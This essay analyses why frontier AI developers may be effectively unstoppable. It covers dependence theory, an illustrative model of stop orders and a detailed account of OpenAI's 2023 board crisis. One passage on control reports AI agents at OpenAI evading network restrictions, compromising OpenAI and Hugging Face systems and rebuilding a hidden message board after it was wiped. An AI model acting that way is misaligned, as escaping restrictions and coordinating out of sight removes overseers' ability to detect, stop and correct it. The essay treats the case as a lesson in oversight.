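# Effectively unstoppable actors without formal sovereignty: AI developers and the networks that depend on them

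## Formal authority, effective authority and who depends on whom in AI

An actor is effectively unstoppable when others have the legal right to stop it but cannot, in practice, do so without too much harm to themselves or the people they answer to. The actor may be a person, a company or a group of companies that need one another. It has no right to rule anybody, and courts, boards and ministers can lawfully give it orders.

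The idea matters for AI because of the position of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI's ChatGPT has more than a billion users. Its rival Anthropic sells its Claude models mostly to businesses. Governments both regulate companies like these and buy from them.

A body can hold every legal power it needs over such an actor and still be unable to use it. OpenAI's board had the right to dismiss the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023, but he returned within days. A less clear example is the Swiss regulator FINMA, which had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse, used many of them and voiced concerns for years. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026), a paper about control over frontier AI, recounts that FINMA never used its strongest power. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. FINMA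 later said that it also needed stronger tools, so reluctance was probably only part of the problem.

Sovereignty is the strongest claim to authority. *Oligarchic sovereignty* (2025), a collection of essays on technology billionaires by Atal, Taggart and colleagues, uses the term to mean the authority to govern others without outside interference. International lawyers also look for recognition by existing states. No AI company is sovereign in this sense. Formal authority is a weaker claim, the legal right to give a binding order, such as a board's right to dismiss an executive. Effective authority is the ability to give an order that people carry out and that stays in force. In November 2023, OpenAI's board had the formal authority to dismiss its chief executive but turned out to lack the effective authority to make the dismissal last.

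Dependence often explains the gap between formal and effective authority. It means how much one party needs what another supplies, given what it could get elsewhere. A hospital that uses one developer's model for everything barely depends on that developer if it can quickly switch to a rival. The hospital's replacement time is how long it would need to restore the service from another source. If that is a year, the hospital's managers, and any minister responsible for them, have a strong reason not to act against the supplier.

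### Unstoppable by whom, and from doing what?

Suppose a ministry processes benefit claims with one developer's model. The ministry has no power to stop the developer from training its next model, though its government may. The ministry can lawfully stop using the current model. Doing so by Friday would halt payments, but a switch over eighteen months might take some money and a lot of staff time. The developer is therefore unstoppable only in the short term, because with enough time the ministry could replace it like an ordinary supplier.

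So "unstoppable" needs four details: who is trying to stop the actor, from doing what, with what losses, and within what time. An order to delay one release is far less disruptive for everyone than an order to close the company. Whether an actor can be stopped also depends greatly on who is trying. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that each developer can slow its own work but none can slow the others, which makes the industry as a whole hard to stop from inside even if every company in it could stop tomorrow. Claims that a company "cannot be stopped" often omit two or three of these details, which makes them impossible to test.

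### How this differs from monopoly, bailouts and armed force

Dependence can exist without monopoly, because competing products may all rely on the same supplier. Marciniak (2026) makes this point in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* about AI models that share a cloud provider or a chip supplier. He also describes how customers adapt their data, workflows, security processes and staff skills to one company's products, which makes leaving more expensive than list prices suggest. He sees the greatest risk to people's rights where a service is important to economic or social life, the provider is difficult to replace, its decisions are opaque and the people affected cannot get an effective review. Size alone worries him much less. The first two of these conditions nearly define dependence, while the other two concern what a dependent party can do about a decision it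 dislikes.

"Too big to fail" is a more closely related concept. It describes a failing firm that a government rescues because its collapse would hurt too many others. An effectively unstoppable firm can be financially healthy, but the same fear of hurting others may keep anyone from ordering it to stop.

Armed force is the easiest form of power to separate from the others. The East India Company and other colonial corporations kept their own armies, but today's technology companies do not. Atal and colleagues note that the owners of these companies rely on the state even when they try to turn private land into self-governing territory. A government that has decided to accept the consequences of stopping an AI developer will not face armed resistance from it.

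One of two recent ideas for describing this kind of power is "tech extensity", which dates from 2026 and refers to a company, product or tool that has spread through so many layers of a system that removing it would leave gaps nobody could fill. Its opposite, "intensity", means being indispensable because you are the best, and lasts only until someone better appears. Extensity requires neither a monopoly nor a good product. The spread rarely reverses because expanding is easy for the company, while leaving is hard for each user or government acting alone. This describes office software and email rather well. It fits AI models less securely, since some customers can change models with little work, and AI itself might make migrations easier by doing the tedious parts. The idea also provides no measure of how far a product must spread before removing it becomes impossible, and "impossible" leaves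 the same four things unspecified as "unstoppable" does.

The better-known idea is "technopolarity", from the political scientist Ian Bremmer. In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, he summarised his 2021 *Foreign Affairs* essay on the idea, which argued that the internet was bringing a change that could end the system of territorial states that goes back to 1648. *Technopolarity* (2023), from Eurasia Group, the consultancy he founded, defines the idea more fully. The largest technology companies come to rival states, with influence based on control over data, algorithms and servers instead of territory and military might. On this account, they have an advantage because they run digital space, where governments have little control, and because they provide a growing share of the infrastructure that economies and governments need.

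Critics were quick to object. The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?* answered "Not really", and the international relations scholar Daniel Drezner titled his reply *“Technopolarity” Is Not a Thing*. The plainest objection is that a government can fine, split or shut a company, but no company can do that to a government. Jack Taggart and Seth Schindler, in their essay for Atal and colleagues, go further and describe American technology firms as strategic assets that the state conscripts. They point to Apple, which tried to stay neutral between the United States and China. The Trump administration reprimanded it for not moving its supply chain home.

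In a 2025 follow-up, *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, Bremmer describes American export bans on advanced chips and China's success in reining in its technology sector. He concedes that frontier technologies cannot scale without state support. He now fears a fusion of state and corporate power, with technology leaders helping to run the state that is supposed to regulate them. But he still holds that Europe's new digital laws and America's antitrust suits did not change who writes the rules online.

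The critics seem right that technology companies are not sovereigns and remain subject to state power. But an actor can be effectively unstoppable without rivaling the United States in general. It is enough that, at a particular moment, signing a particular order against it would do the official responsible more harm than that official is willing to accept.

### What it takes to control something

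Rosenbacke and colleagues offer a more useful test than asking who is more powerful. They say control requires a person who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it, stop the system and reverse what it did, and who has something to lose by failing to act. Warning, auditing and publishing do not count as control, however valuable they are.

Each step can fail separately. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) got around network restrictions during internal training and testing at OpenAI and compromised parts of its systems and those of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. OpenAI had the authority to stop the agents during those two months, but the first step, detection, was incomplete. Its attempt to stop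 them was also only partly effective. OpenAI wiped the message board that the agents had set up among themselves, but they built another within days of the evaluations restarting.

Reversal is the hardest step because some decisions cannot be undone. According to the paper, control over those decisions exists only if someone can intervene beforehand. The definition of control should therefore include time. If a system changes faster than its overseers can understand it and respond, "formal authority may remain while practical control disappears."

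They also distinguish technical control, which is whether anyone can monitor, constrain or halt a system, from institutional control, which is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to halt it. An off switch is of little use if the only person allowed to press it isn't told about the problem in time. In frontier AI, the abilities to build, check and stop systems are divided among different groups. Developers build the systems and make the decisions, independent evaluators examine the systems and warn of problems, and governments can regulate only within their own borders. No developer appears to have said yet who outside the company could stop anything.

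However, the definition includes "something to lose by failing to act" but leaves out what a regulator could lose by acting. A regulator might detect the problem, challenge the company, hold a working stop order and be able to undo the damage, yet not use the order because shutting down the developer would also shut down hospitals and tax offices. The size of that loss depends on who relies on whom.

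### Who depends on whom

Nvidia designs advanced AI processors and the software that goes with them, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures advanced chips. In the filing for its initial public offering, Anthropic warns that any restriction or delay on advanced chips from Taiwan or TSMC would harm its business, according to a Financial Express summary. A supplier like this is a chokepoint, a link that many others must pass through and that somebody can close to them.

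Cloud providers own data centres and rent out computing capacity. Amazon, Google and Microsoft together have 63 per cent of the world market, according to Sarah Logan's essay for Atal and colleagues. AI developers depend on cloud providers both to run their models and to sell them. Sales through cloud providers' marketplaces brought in 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023, and the same cloud companies develop models that compete with Claude. Governments also depend on cloud providers, and Indonesia has moved its entire immigration service to Amazon's cloud. In another of the essays, Alina Utrata points out that a company in this position does not need to lobby or persuade any official, because it can turn off a system on which the state depends.

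AI developers are at the centre of this network of dependence. Investors fund their computing and then need the companies to keep growing to earn a return. Staff supply knowledge that is hard to replace, and they can take it elsewhere. Customers supply revenue. According to Anthropic's filing, its five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Losing all five together would hurt the company, but none accounted for more than 10 per cent, so even a very large customer probably cannot change much at Anthropic by threatening to leave on its own.

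Governments write the rules for AI developers and also buy from them. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that some governments depend on the companies for investments or taxes. One minister may therefore want to restrict a company that another minister's department relies on.

No party controls the whole chain. This could make a developer easier to stop, since a chip maker, a cloud provider or a government might each be able to halt it without the others' consent. But each would lose money or services by acting, so each may wait for another to go first. Which happens presumably depends on how long the party concerned could do without the developer.

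### How many people and firms rely on AI now

OpenAI and Anthropic have very large numbers of users by their own counts. OpenAI told journalists on 2 December that ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users and over 100 million paying ones, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). OpenAI's Adam Fry told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI: ChatGPT Search Is About 20% of Google's*, that the weekly figure had grown from one billion in two months. Anthropic disclosed about 40 million customers when it went public in November.

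Anthropic's business customers are fewer and matter more to its revenue. At the end of September 2026, more than 11,900 of them had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, up from about 950 a year earlier. They include more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

AI use is more uneven across the economy as a whole. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put it at 17 to 20 per cent of businesses between December 2025 and May 2026. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* charts Census figures showing that it had reached 24.6 per cent by early October. Use is much higher among large firms. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) calculated an average of 40.7 per cent for those with 250 or more employees over the six surveys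 to early October. He also shows that older figures are not comparable, because until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI "in producing goods or services", whereas it now asks about any business function.

Other surveys find much higher rates of AI use. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 per cent of the firms were using AI. A Goldman Sachs survey found 86 per cent among small businesses (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026), but it covered only alumni of the bank's training programme, who are not typical small-business owners.

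Use of AI is a poor guide to dependence on it. Only 15 per cent of those Goldman Sachs alumni had fully integrated AI into their core operations. Census data in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* show that 57 per cent of the firms that had adopted AI used it in three business functions or fewer. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. A firm that has noticed no benefit from AI could presumably survive losing it for now, but the same executives expect sizable effects within three years.

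One survey comes closer to measuring dependence directly. In a 2026 U.S. Chamber of Commerce report, 78 per cent of small businesses that use AI said that limiting access would slow their growth, and 75 per cent said it would hurt their bottom line, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026). The figures warrant some caution because the Chamber is a business lobby and the same report highlights small businesses' worries about a patchwork of state privacy and AI laws. They also concern access to AI in general, so a firm that could move from ChatGPT to Claude in a week might well give the same answer as one that could not move at all.

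## How dependence produces power, and when it blocks an order to stop

A customer's dependence on a supplier gives the supplier power over the customer. *Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson, 1962) builds a general theory on that link. Most of its examples concern children, couples and small groups, but Emerson, a sociologist, wanted the theory to apply to larger communities too.

Emerson defined one party's dependence on another as rising with how much it wants something the other can provide or withhold, and falling with how easily it could get the same thing elsewhere, given the expense and difficulty of switching. He left open exactly how the two factors combine, because he thought only observation could settle that.

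He then defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and equated it with B's dependence on A (Pab = Dba). Since each party usually has some power over the other, a full description also needs the reverse equation, Pba = Dab. A's power advantage is Pab minus Pba.

On this account, power belongs to a relationship and not to a person or company. The same developer may have a lot of power over a hospital and hardly any over the firm that makes its chips, so calling it powerful means little without specifying over whom. Power is also a potential, which becomes visible when one party demands something that the other does not want to do. A supplier that no regulator has tried to stop may therefore have a great deal of power that nobody has observed.

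Emerson suspected that scarcity matters more than usefulness, and that people value a physicist above a plumber mainly because physicists are harder to replace. If he is right, a mediocre AI model that a ministry cannot remove quickly gives its developer more power over the ministry than an excellent model with three close rivals.

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik applied similar reasoning to organisations in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), the founding book of resource dependence theory. Emerson's work is the basis for that theory, according to Jaquette's university lecture slides, *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson’s Theory of Power*. Like Emerson, Pfeffer and Salancik ask how important a resource is to an organisation and how few alternatives the organisation has, and they also ask how much discretion the supplier has over the resource. A water company that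 must by law serve everyone at a regulated price has less power over a factory than the factory's need for water suggests. AI developers mostly have wide discretion, since they can retire a model, raise its price or change the rules for using it.

### How a weaker party can reduce the imbalance

Emerson used his two equations to derive four ways to rebalance a relationship. Suppose a ministry depends on a developer far more than the developer depends on it.

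The ministry could want less from the developer, for instance by keeping the most important decisions with human caseworkers. It could also find other sources, just as home builders who all borrow from one lender would welcome any new lender, in Emerson's example. It could make the developer value the relationship more by giving it status, since Emerson notes that prestige is easy to give and highly valued. Or it could join the developer's other customers and negotiate as one. Emerson's example is trade unions, which deprive the stronger party of its alternatives. Losing all its customers would matter to a developer that might barely notice losing one ministry.

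He did not claim to know in general which of these a weaker party will choose. These options can also interfere with each other. A prestigious government contract might give a developer more reason to keep officials happy, but it would probably also lead more departments to use that developer's models.

Emerson distinguishes all four from what he calls cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes its values so that giving in hurts less. A ministry might rewrite its privacy rules to fit a developer's terms and stop noticing the conflict. The ministry would still be just as dependent on the developer and as exposed to its next demand.

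Emerson's account of authority follows from the same idea. He treats authority as power that a group backs and limits. A dean can make a professor hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty supports the demand. If the dean ordered the professor to polish the dean's car, the faculty would take the professor's side. This suggests one way formal authority can fail to become effective authority. A minister's legal right to stop a supplier doesn't depend on anyone's support, but the hospitals and tax offices affected by the order may side with the supplier.

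### Authority can also fail for lack of information

Dependence is only one reason why people with the right to decide may not control the decision. Another is that a subordinate often knows more than the boss, which the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) studied in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from "real authority", effective control over decisions. They observe that shareholders have limited control over their board, while top executives may dominate the board and then approve whatever their own divisions propose.

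In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to learn which of several projects is best. The superior picks the project she prefers if she succeeds, and otherwise approves the subordinate's proposal, because she might do worse by choosing blindly. Suppose a regulator has a 20 per cent chance of understanding a decision, and the developer independently has a 90 per cent chance. The regulator gets the outcome it prefers 20 per cent of the time. In 8 per cent of cases neither understands the decision, and nothing happens. In the remaining 72 per cent (0.8 × 0.9), only the developer understands it, and the regulator approves the developer's proposal despite having the power to overrule it.

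Approving a proposal blindly makes sense here only because Aghion and Tirole assume that the subordinate's favourite project benefits the superior on average. That assumption may be reasonable for a division manager who wants a new factory. But for an AI release that might do serious harm, the average benefit could be negative, and in that case a regulator who does not understand the proposal should refuse it.

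Several things give the subordinate more real authority in the model, including a superior with too much to oversee, a decision that cannot wait, and power split among several superiors who must all agree. All three are easy to imagine in AI regulation. If the two parties' aims differ enough, the subordinate also shares less information when the superior has the final say, for fear of how she will use it.

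Aghion and Tirole do not treat every gap between formal and real authority as a failure, because weak control also has advantages. Subordinates who expect their superior to overrule them put less effort into finding good projects, so the superior may do better by knowing less.

Ignorance and dependence need different remedies. Better monitoring would have helped OpenAI's engineers in May 2026, when they did not understand what their agents were doing. It would not help a minister who understands the danger but cannot run the benefits system without the supplier. Aghion and Tirole's model does not cover this problem. It leaves out any threat by the subordinate to quit because, in the basic set-up, the superior never chooses anything that would make quitting worthwhile.

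### Why officials hold back when nobody has threatened them

A business can influence a government without making a threat or hiring a lobbyist. The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the best-known explanation in his 1982 article *The Market as Prison*. Farrelly (2007), in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, summarises it by asking why no government doubles the minimum wage overnight. Firms would invest less or move abroad, and unemployment would rise. Nobody has to organise this punishment, because it results from many firms making ordinary business decisions. A government cannot order people to invest or hire, so it has to offer them reasons to.

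This is structural power, the influence a business has because officials need its investment or services. *Behind Structural Power Lies Structuring Power* (2016), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, presents the argument that businesses make the final decisions about where capital goes, so politicians have to pay attention to them. According to Social Science Works' *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think*, Lindblom came to think that governments depend on the private sector for their public legitimacy, since high unemployment brings governments down.

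In 1987, David Vogel, another political scientist, pressed the objection that businesses often lose. Culpepper (2015), in *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era*, agrees that earlier scholars struggled to reconcile the state's supposed dependence on capital with the frequent defeats of business. Later researchers have mostly responded by treating structural power as varying between countries, periods and individual firms. This view is more believable but predicts less. Applying it requires finding out how much a particular government needs a particular firm.

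A firm's ability to leave can change as well. Farrell and Newman (2015), in *Structuring Power*, argue that regulators and businesses both try to shape the options for exit. A regulator can extend its rules to firms based elsewhere, or try to change the rules of other countries. If a country regulates every AI model sold to its citizens, a developer can't escape the rules by moving its headquarters abroad unless it also gives up those customers.

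Technology companies may also gain influence from their users' dependence on them. Culpepper and Thelen (2020), in *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, say that politicians fear the anger of users who would lose something they rely on every day. They call this influence platform power, and say it requires great scale, though not a monopoly, and a direct connection to a large number of consumers. They add that politicians do not expect Google or Facebook to stop investing if regulation goes against them, and that these firms employ relatively few people. American internet companies spent $50 million on lobbying in 2017, three times as much as in 2009, but Culpepper and Thelen doubt that lobbying is the companies' main source of influence.

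Companies can also call on their users openly. Good Authority's *Uber wants to limit its drivers’ rights in California*, an interview with Thelen, mentions that Google used its services to lobby Australians against a law that would have made it pay for news. Usually companies don't need to campaign, because politicians anticipate users' reaction and never propose such laws.

Culpepper and Thelen contrast platforms with electricity companies. Because customers cannot do without the grid, they want the state to control the company that runs it. Dependence can therefore make people demand regulation or resist it, seemingly according to whether they think the supplier is on their side. The alliance between a platform and its users can break when their interests visibly diverge, or when users start to think as citizens instead of consumers, as many did when Facebook's effects on elections and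 privacy became a political issue.

ChatGPT could plausibly give OpenAI platform power. Anthropic's position is less clear, because businesses that rely heavily on Claude might behave like electricity customers and want a regulator to control Claude's price and terms. They would presumably still object to an order to switch it off.

### An illustrative model of an order to stop

These theories explain why an authority might hesitate, but not at what point it would give up. A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate how that point might arise.

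Suppose an authority could shut down an AI supplier and so prevent some harm. Several public agencies use the supplier, and each would lose something every month until it had a replacement. The authority gives the order only if

harm averted > the sum, over all dependents it cares about, of (loss per month × replacement time).

The two quantities on the right roughly match Emerson's two sources of dependence. Loss per month reflects how much an agency values the service, and replacement time reflects how hard it is to get elsewhere.

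Suppose the harm averted is 800 units and each agency loses 5 units a month. If replacement takes six months, each agency loses 30 units.

| Agencies | Replacement time | Total loss | Harm averted | Does the authority stop the supplier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 6 months | 780 | 800 | Yes |
| 27 | 6 months | 810 | 800 | No |
| 40 | 6 months | 1,200 | 800 | No |
| 40 | 3 months | 600 | 800 | Yes |

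When 26 agencies have contracts with the supplier, the authority can credibly threaten to stop it. The threat is no longer credible once a 27th agency signs, even though the authority has the same legal powers and the supplier has not broken a rule, made a threat or improved its product.

Replacement time matters as much as the number of agencies. If it falls from six months to three, the authority can still act with as many as 53 agencies on the system. Halving the monthly loss would have the same effect, but agencies might have to use the service less to achieve that. Measures such as keeping a second supplier ready can shorten replacement time while letting agencies keep most of the benefit.

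In practice, replacement time probably rises with the number of agencies that have to move, because they would all need the same engineers and spare computing capacity at once. If 20 agencies leaving together needed eight months instead of six, they would lose 800 in total. The authority would then lose its net reason to act at 20 agencies instead of 27.

The outcome also depends on whose losses the authority cares about. An authority that answers for only ten of the 27 agencies counts a loss of 300 and goes ahead with the order. A regulator in a country where few people use the supplier could therefore be freer to act than one in the supplier's largest market, although less of the supplier's business might be within its reach. The problem is likely to be worst where the government is a major customer.

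### Why agencies do not count this cost

The 27th agency's managers compare the supplier's price and quality with the alternatives. If they are careful, they also consider how a sudden loss of service would harm their own agency. Nobody asks them to consider how their contract affects the authority's power over the supplier, and they have little reason to do so on their own.

The loss they are ignoring is large if a credible threat of a stop would deter the supplier from causing the harm. With 26 agencies, the public would then avoid 800 of harm and the agencies would lose nothing. If the threat would not deter the supplier, the public loses only 20 when the authority can no longer give the order in an emergency, because a stop would prevent 800 of harm but cause the agencies 780 in losses.

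Suppose the supplier has a 1 per cent chance each year of doing something that calls for a stop if the threat of one is credible, and an 11 per cent chance if it is not. With 26 agencies, the threat is credible and the expected cost is 1 per cent of 780, or about 8 a year. With 27, it is no longer credible and the expected cost is 11 per cent of 800, or 88. The new contract therefore costs the public about 80 a year. If it saves the agency 10, the managers will sign it, and it will look like a good decision in their own accounts.

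The last agency to join deserves no more blame than the others, since any of the 27 could restore the threat by leaving. But an agency that left would bear the whole burden of its departure, while everyone shared the benefit. Agencies may even feel safer as more of them join. An agency that is one of 40 customers can reasonably expect that no authority will cut off its supplier, so it loses one of its few private reasons to keep an alternative ready.

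An agency that foresaw the problem would still have trouble solving it alone, because if it didn't buy from the supplier, another could take its place as the 27th. Someone would have to count how many agencies relied on the supplier, and under ordinary purchasing rules no single buyer has that job. Emerson's coalition would help, since agencies that bought jointly would at least know how many of them shared a supplier.

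### When the supplier needs its customers too

So far the model has included only the dependents' losses. A supplier also suffers when it loses its customers, and this can cancel much of its advantage. In Emerson's terms, if the developer and the government depend on each other equally, neither has a power advantage and neither should dominate.

For example, governments have paid for enormous bailouts to save large banks, but the largest banks in the American market depend on the American state's goodwill because they make most of their money there, as Duck of Minerva's *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics* points out. The same could apply to an AI developer whose main customers, investors and data centres are in one country.

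Mutual dependence produces power partly through uncertainty about what the other side will do. In the example of the 27 agencies, stopping the supplier costs 810 and prevents 800. If the supplier were sure that the authority would decide on these figures alone, it could ignore the threat of a stop. But if a stop would cost the supplier 2,000 and its managers see a 10 per cent chance that the authority will act anyway, their expected loss is 200. They should then be willing to accept new safety conditions that cost up to 200 if this removes the risk, so the authority could win concessions with a threat that it would probably not carry out.

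Emerson argues that when power in a relationship is balanced, each side may still have profound control over the other, and he suggests that the relationship itself may control them both. Two parties that could ruin each other have reason to be careful, but also to avoid any serious confrontation. A government and a developer in that position might settle every small dispute sensibly and still be unable to stop a dangerous project on which both had come to rely. People outside the relationship would bear the harm without having had a say in it.

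### Where the model fails

The authority in the model knows every loss exactly, but real officials have to estimate them. With 27 agencies, an error of 2 per cent can reverse the decision. If each agency would lose 4.9 a month instead of 5, the total falls from 810 to about 794 and the authority should act. Much of the information comes from the supplier and from agencies that do not want to move, and both have reason to exaggerate the losses. Officials may also give up on a stop with easily tolerable losses because nobody has tested how long a switch takes. They can just as easily underestimate the losses, since an agency may discover only after losing a service how many other systems relied on it.

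The losses are also hard to compare. Farrelly, writing about economic reforms, recommends something close to this model: go ahead when the likely benefits outweigh the likely punishments. But he adds that people cannot easily compare a benefit to future generations with a benefit to patients or taxpayers now. The harm from an AI system may be uncertain and years away, while stopping it would interrupt benefit payments immediately. An official who expects voters to notice only the missed payments will give them too much weight.

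Anger, however, can make an authority harder to deter. Officials and voters sometimes want to punish a company regardless of the losses, especially if they think it has deceived or humiliated them. This may lead to a foolish order, and the supplier can no longer rely on the authority weighing those losses before it acts.

An authority also has to consider how other suppliers will respond. Stopping the one with 27 customers causes a net loss of 10, but that loss may be worth accepting to keep the authority's threats credible if backing down would encourage five similar companies to ignore the same rule. Aghion and Tirole describe a related effect, in which a superior who deals repeatedly with the same subordinate builds a reputation for intervening when the matter is important. Precedent can also discourage action, since a sudden shutdown might frighten investors in companies that have done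 nothing wrong.

The model's most serious weakness is probably that it allows only a full stop. An authority can usually do something smaller, such as fining the supplier, forbidding it to take new customers, delaying its next AI model or switching off one dangerous function. Suppose switching off one function would make each of the 27 agencies lose 1 a month for six months, or 162 in total, and would prevent 300 of the 800 in harm. The authority should switch it off even though it cannot justify closing the supplier, so a supplier that is safe from closure may still have to obey many smaller orders.

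Advance notice of a full stop can help even more, because agencies that move off the service before the stop takes effect lose little more than the cost of moving. This works only if ending the harm can be delayed and the supplier keeps the service running throughout the notice period.

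## Staff and investors against a board: OpenAI in November 2023

A company's board can have as much trouble enforcing its orders as a government. OpenAI's directors did not answer to shareholders when they dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but they reversed the decision after five days.

Many of the details came out in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, who accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission. Directors and executives testified at the trial in Oakland, California, in 2026, some by recorded deposition. Their accounts call for some caution because the events were years old and most of the witnesses had reputations to protect. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from the case, notes that the exhibits are a partial record chosen to support Musk's claims.

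### A board with no shareholders to answer to

Investors in a start-up usually get board seats in return for their money (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*). At OpenAI, by contrast, a nonprofit's board governed everything, including the for-profit subsidiary that raised capital and sold products. The independent directors held no equity, according to OpenAI's dismissal announcement (2023). Investors in the subsidiary had to accept that OpenAI's charter came first, even if this cost them their whole stake (Hetzner, 2023, *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*).

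Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI and had no seat on the board. It could veto mergers and changes to OpenAI's structure, but apparently not the choice of chief executive. According to Piedmont Exedra, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk, told the jury that a nonprofit has no owners and that its board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission.

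The board had six members: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, but waited until several departures had left the board with a majority that was "not obviously friendly" with Altman.

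When the independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence, he sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He did not send it to Altman, because he expected Altman to find a way to make the discussions disappear. The independent directors also had their own concerns. McCauley testified that Altman resisted oversight and that she doubted what he told the board. She and Toner had learned of ChatGPT's launch in 2022 from social media. Altman replied that the board had discussed a chat product for months, and that the release was only a "research preview" of existing technology.

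### From dismissal to return

On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors signed Altman's dismissal. They told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would be interim chief executive. At noon on Friday they told Altman and published an announcement. The only reason it gave was that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Murati had told Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as president. He resigned within hours. Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a handful of other researchers left the same night.

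By Saturday the directors were negotiating. *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* (Oreskovic, 2023) collects press reports that they agreed in principle to resign and restore Altman, then hesitated and missed a 5 p.m. deadline to prevent mass resignations. Meanwhile, Altman and Brockman were pitching a new AI company to investors. That evening Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, reported that a new subsidiary was ready for Altman and that the papers would be filed as soon as the state office opened on Monday.

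The board also considered a merger that would have put Anthropic, a rival, in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever remembered a call about it that weekend. He opposed the merger, but recalled that the other directors were much more supportive. The talks ended very quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles, which he could not describe. Microsoft's veto over mergers would probably have been another obstacle.

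On Sunday, Murati and other executives pressed the board to bring Altman back and resign. The board instead replaced Murati as chief executive with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch, and said it stood by its decision to remove Altman. Shear threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. On Sunday night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman, Brockman and colleagues would join Microsoft.

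On Monday, staff signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and Brockman and then resigned. They said Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone. Fan and Nguyen count nearly 670 signatures from 700 employees that day. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) gives a total of more than 750 within days, and TechTarget's *Altman to return after OpenAI employees threaten mass exodus* puts the staff at 770. On either count, more than nine in ten employees signed. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever also signed.

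Tuesday's negotiations were about who would sit on the new board. Altman discussed candidates by text message with Nadella, Smith and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. Nadella turned down one, and Scott gave another a "strong strong no". That night OpenAI announced that Altman would return, with a board of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, the economist Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, the only member of the old board to remain.

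Altman did not get everything he wanted. Neither he nor Brockman received a seat on the first new board, and he accepted an investigation into the events behind his dismissal. Smith thought it "too risky" to let Summers decide Altman's future, but Altman agreed to Summers to get a deal. Taylor testified that the outgoing directors technically appointed their successors (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). The board therefore kept its formal authority throughout and used it to reverse its dismissal of Altman.

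### What each party could withdraw

The staff made an exit threat, a threat to leave and take something valuable with them. They could resign within days, while OpenAI would have needed far longer to hire people with the same skills. The board's best protection would have been the support of enough senior people to keep the company running without Altman.

Murati was the obvious person to start with, because she had supplied most of Sutskever's screenshots. She learned of the dismissal less than a day in advance. Toner testified that Murati wanted the board to "legitimize" its decision before she would stay on as interim chief executive, and that she never told her team how much her complaints had contributed to it. Toner thought Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and didn't realize that her own choice would help decide the outcome.

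Outside investors could withdraw money that the staff were about to receive. Thrive Capital, possibly with others, had offered to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The offer was open until early December. Fortune (2023) reported on 20 November that nobody had yet wired the money and that the deal was almost certain not to go ahead without Altman. SemiAnalysis estimated that the sale would have made each key employee's holdings worth more than $10 million.

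The buyers could withdraw almost at once, so the board acted when its staff had an unusually large sum to lose. It could have waited a few weeks for the sale to close, which would have weakened the financial pressure on employees, though they would still have held other equity. But the buyers might then have accused the directors of letting them pay full price while secretly planning to remove Altman.

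Oreskovic notes that Forbes, citing anonymous sources, reported that other investors were considering lawsuits and hoped Microsoft would join them in withholding computing power. Nadella denied at the trial that he had demanded Altman's reinstatement. The directors had reason to worry even if Microsoft said nothing, because OpenAI had given it exclusive rights to provide cloud computing and probably had no other supplier that could take over quickly. Cutting OpenAI off would also have hurt Microsoft, which had built OpenAI's technology into its own products. The directors might have tested this mutual dependence by explaining themselves to Nadella and asking him to guarantee the service for some months. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from them, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

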